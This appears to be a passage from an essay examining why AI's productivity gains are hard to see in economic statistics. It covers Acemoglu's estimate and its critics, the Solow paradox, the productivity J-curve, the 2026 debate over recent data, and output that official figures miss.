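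Each of Acemoglu's inputs is open to question. He got the 4.6 percent by multiplying an estimate that AI could help with 19.9 percent of tasks by the 23 percent that Svanberg and colleagues found worth automating in computer vision. The 23 percent figure is now out of date. He based the saving on early experiments in which AI reduced labour costs by an average of 27 percent, then scaled it down because labour is only a little over half of all costs. Newer models should save more, but experiments can also exaggerate the saving. Imas points out in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* that participants are often told to use the tool and trained to use it well, while ordinary workers may get no such help.

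*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) applies the rule with much larger inputs. It multiplies the same 19.9 percent of tasks by a productivity gain of 175.1 percent and a labour share of 57 percent, which gives about 20 percent over ten years. However, the rule requires a cost saving, which cannot exceed 100 percent. A worker who becomes 175 percent more productive needs about 64 percent less time to do the same work. With that figure, the gain is about 7 percent, though it could be as high as 12 percent if firms did much more of the work that had become cheap.

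| Assumption | Share of tasks | Saving on them | Gain over ten years | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's inputs | 4.6 percent | 14.4 percent | 0.7 percent | 0.07 points |
| Every exposed task is worth automating | 19.9 percent | 14.4 percent | 2.9 percent | 0.3 points |
| AI also saves 64 percent of the labour | 19.9 percent | 36 percent | 7.2 percent | 0.7 points |
| AI does half of all paid work at half the cost | 50 percent | 28.5 percent | 14 percent | 1.3 points |

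The use of generative AI suggests a small effect on productivity so far. The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* cites an estimate that 41 percent of American workers used generative AI at work in November 2025. If they used it for a tenth of their hours and saved 27 percent of the labour in that time, and labour makes up 57 percent of costs, the total gain would be about 0.6 percent, or 0.2 points a year since ChatGPT's release three years earlier. Use has grown since then, but even twice that effect would be hard to see because productivity figures vary so much.

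A large saving on a small share of work barely changes the total. If translation made up 0.1 percent of the economy's costs and AI made it 90 percent cheaper, the economy would make a one-time gain of 0.09 percent. Most translators could therefore lose their livelihoods without any visible change in national productivity.

The last row of the table describes AI that is closer to AGI under the economic definition. If firms adopted it over ten years, it would add about as much to productivity growth as earlier technologies did. Syverson (2026), an economist at the University of Chicago, writes that earlier productivity booms added 1 to 1.5 points a year for a decade or two, and that the economy easily absorbed the effects on employment. If firms adopted the same AI in two years, it would add almost 7 points a year. Syverson thinks the labour market might be unable to cope with 5 to 10 extra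 points a year. The same AI could therefore cause mass unemployment or very little, depending on how fast firms adopted it.

Hulten's rule works best for small changes, and it leaves out work that AI makes possible for the first time. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* objects that Acemoglu sets aside AI's effect on research, which could double productivity growth if more fields came to rely on computing for their discoveries. Making tax returns cheaper raises productivity once, but faster research could make productivity grow faster every year. This objection looks stronger now than when Acemoglu made his estimate, because AI has since solved famous problems in mathematics, although a theorem doesn't raise productivity until someone uses it to make something.

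### Solow's paradox

In 1987, the economist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." American labour productivity grew by about 1.5 percent a year from 1987 to 1995, although personal computers were already common in offices. Between 1995 and 2004, it grew by nearly 3 percent a year.

Researchers at the San Francisco Fed write that if today resembles the mid-1990s, an AI boom may have begun that "will only become clear in retrospect" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). Executives surveyed by Baslandze and colleagues perceived an average gain from AI of 1.8 percent for 2025, three times the 0.6 percent that researchers estimated from indicators such as revenue (detailed results are in the Richmond Fed's *AI Survey Appendix*).

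We should be careful with the parallel, though. People remember Solow's remark mainly because a productivity boom followed. Many technologies don't show up in the productivity statistics because they never raise productivity much, and those cases don't become famous.

### The productivity J-curve

Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call their explanation for such delays the productivity J-curve. To benefit from a technology as versatile as AI, firms have to retrain staff and redesign how they work. This is an investment, but accountants seldom record it as one.

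Suppose a firm has 100 employees and sells $20 million worth of services a year. It assigns five of them to spend a year redesigning its work around AI, and sales fall to $19 million. Measured output per hour falls by 5 percent. Statisticians would have counted a warehouse built by those five employees as output, but they don't count the redesign. The next year, all 100 employees return to normal work, and the redesign raises sales to $22 million. Measured productivity rises by 16 percent. Total factor productivity now overstates the firm's efficiency, because part of the new output is a return on an asset that nobody recorded. On a graph, measured productivity dips and then rises in the shape of a J.

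Syverson says that for earlier technologies, statistics could understate productivity for well over a decade, with a total error of more than 10 percent. He therefore argues that slow measured growth doesn't show that AI is having no effect. That is true, but it makes the theory too easy to defend, because weak growth could mean that firms are investing for the future, and strong growth that the investment is paying off.

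Researchers can test the J-curve explanation without waiting until the 2030s. For unrecorded investment to hide one percentage point of growth every year, it would have to keep rising by 1 percent of output a year. After five years, firms would be devoting an extra 5 percent of their output to reorganisation. Spending on that scale would show up in training hours, consultants' fees and the time managers spend on new projects. The Census Bureau found that many firms have given employees AI tools without otherwise changing how they work, which suggests that hidden investment isn't yet that large. If so, the J-curve can't explain much of the missing growth so far.

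Firms that reorganised early should also start to outperform similar firms that didn't. If the firms that invested most in 2024 still had no measurable advantage by 2029, that would count strongly against the theory as applied to AI, whatever the national figures showed.

### The 2026 dispute

*One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, 2026) describes Brynjolfsson's argument in February 2026 that the AI take-off was visible. The government had just cut its estimate of jobs added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000, while forecasters expected GDP to have grown at an annual rate of 3.7 percent in the fourth quarter. More output from so few extra workers implied that productivity had risen by about 2.7 percent in 2025, nearly double the average of the past decade. Brynjolfsson thought the economy was moving from the investment phase of the J-curve into a "harvest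 phase".

Official figures since then have been less favourable to Brynjolfsson's case. The Bureau now puts productivity growth at 2.2 percent for 2025, down from 3.0 percent in 2024, and business output grew at a rate of only 1.5 percent in the fourth quarter. Brynjolfsson had said that several more periods of strong growth would be needed to confirm a trend. Productivity grew by 2.1 percent over the latest year, which is respectable but not a sharp acceleration. The Decoder adds that investment in AI could account for much of the GDP growth he cited, and that he co-founded a company that helps businesses adopt AI. Even his co-author Syverson wrote in August that it was too early to know where the economy was on the J-curve.

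Torsten Slok, Apollo's chief economist, wrote in February that AI was "everywhere except in the incoming macroeconomic data", including data on employment, productivity and inflation (Ma, 2026, *AI is everywhere except in the data*). He also found no sign of it in the profit margins of large companies outside the biggest technology firms. Slok concluded that AI would probably help workers in some sectors instead of replacing them in all. But if AI were already helping many workers a great deal, output per hour should be rising because of it. The lack of a visible effect on productivity is therefore evidence against large benefits as well as large-scale replacement.

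#### Surplus staff

*America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, offers a different explanation for faster productivity growth since 2022. CSIS economist Philip Luck argues that firms kept more workers than they needed during the pandemic, then let their workforces shrink relative to output. This raises output per hour without any new technology. Since 2022, output has grown at roughly its earlier pace, while growth in labour has slowed by about 1.3 points a year. In the boom of the late 1990s, by contrast, output growth accelerated.

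If AI were displacing workers, firms would also produce the same output with less labour, so Luck compared industries. Those that had kept the most surplus workers later cut labour the most. None of six measures of AI exposure, including one based on about two million conversations with Claude, predicted which industries cut labour or became more productive. He also cites a San Francisco Fed measure of TFP that corrects for how hard firms are using their workers and equipment. It rose by only 0.07 percent in the year to early 2026.

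Luck's evidence is good reason to doubt that AI started the acceleration. But his industry data stop in 2024, before coding agents were in wide use. He also says that hours are now falling, but the Bureau's figures show them rising slightly in both 2025 and the third quarter of 2026. A firm can shed its surplus staff only once, so workers hoarded in 2021 will be a poor explanation if productivity keeps growing by more than 2 percent a year until 2028.

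Other comparisons between industries suggest a slightly larger role for AI. *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?* (Çakır Melek and Miller, 2026) found faster productivity growth in industries that use more AI, but AI use explained little of the national improvement, most of which came from a few industries. Syverson found a similar pattern, though it was weak enough that it could be due to chance. Syverson's result depended heavily on retail, which became much more productive while using little AI. The relationship was more than twice as strong without retail, but excluding the one sector that doesn't fit the pattern is risky.

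The timing also counts against AI as the original cause of the faster growth. Syverson dates its start to mid-2022, a few months before ChatGPT's release. AI may have contributed since then. Stephen Brown of the forecasting firm Capital Economics points to information and communication companies, whose output rose in late 2025 while their employment fell.

#### The government's forecast

In February, the Congressional Budget Office, which makes economic forecasts for Congress, cautiously assumed that AI would add 0.1 percentage points a year to TFP growth and raise output by 1 percent by 2036. The Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) uses Acemoglu's framework but assumes that AI affects more occupations. According to Ma, it estimates the gain at 1.5 percent by 2035.

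Luck warns that the federal government might have to borrow an extra $2.2 trillion over ten years if the recent improvement in productivity proves temporary. By his figures, the AI adjustment of 0.1 points of growth a year is worth about $300 billion, only about a seventh of that amount. His comparison of industries also can't show that the adjustment is wrong, because it couldn't detect an effect that small.

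#### Labour's share of output

The share of business output that goes to workers as pay and benefits was 53.0 percent in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since records began in 1947. We would expect this share to fall if machines were replacing people, and Restrepo's model predicts that it would fall in an economy with AGI. But the share had been falling for two decades before ChatGPT, and inflation can reduce it too. In the second quarter of 2026, business prices rose at an annual rate of 7.4 percent while hourly pay and benefits rose by 2.4 percent, so a larger part of each sale went to profits and other costs.

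None of these figures provides much evidence about the newest models, because the latest productivity data end in September 2026, the month OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra.

### Output that the statistics miss

The Bureau's main productivity figures cover only businesses. They leave out government, nonprofit institutions and households, which together produce almost a quarter of GDP. If AI helped a public school teach better or let a nonprofit hospital treat more patients, the business figures would not change.

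Free services are hard to count even when a business provides them. Suppose a woman uses a free chatbot to write a letter she would otherwise have paid a lawyer $300 to write. She gets the letter and keeps the money, but recorded output is $300 lower until she spends the money on something else. AI could make people noticeably better off in this way while GDP stayed the same.

Productivity statistics also measure research results poorly. A proof of a famous conjecture has no price, and statisticians generally value research that a company does for itself by what it costs. If AI let a drug company make the same discoveries for $60 million instead of $100 million, recorded investment in research could fall by $40 million. The benefit would appear only later, if the discoveries led to drugs that people bought.

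Some output went uncounted long before ChatGPT, including free web search and online encyclopedias. Uncounted output would have to grow much faster than it used to for the statistics to miss a large acceleration. It also doesn't affect measured hours of work. If AI had replaced workers across the economy and they hadn't found other jobs, total hours would have fallen.
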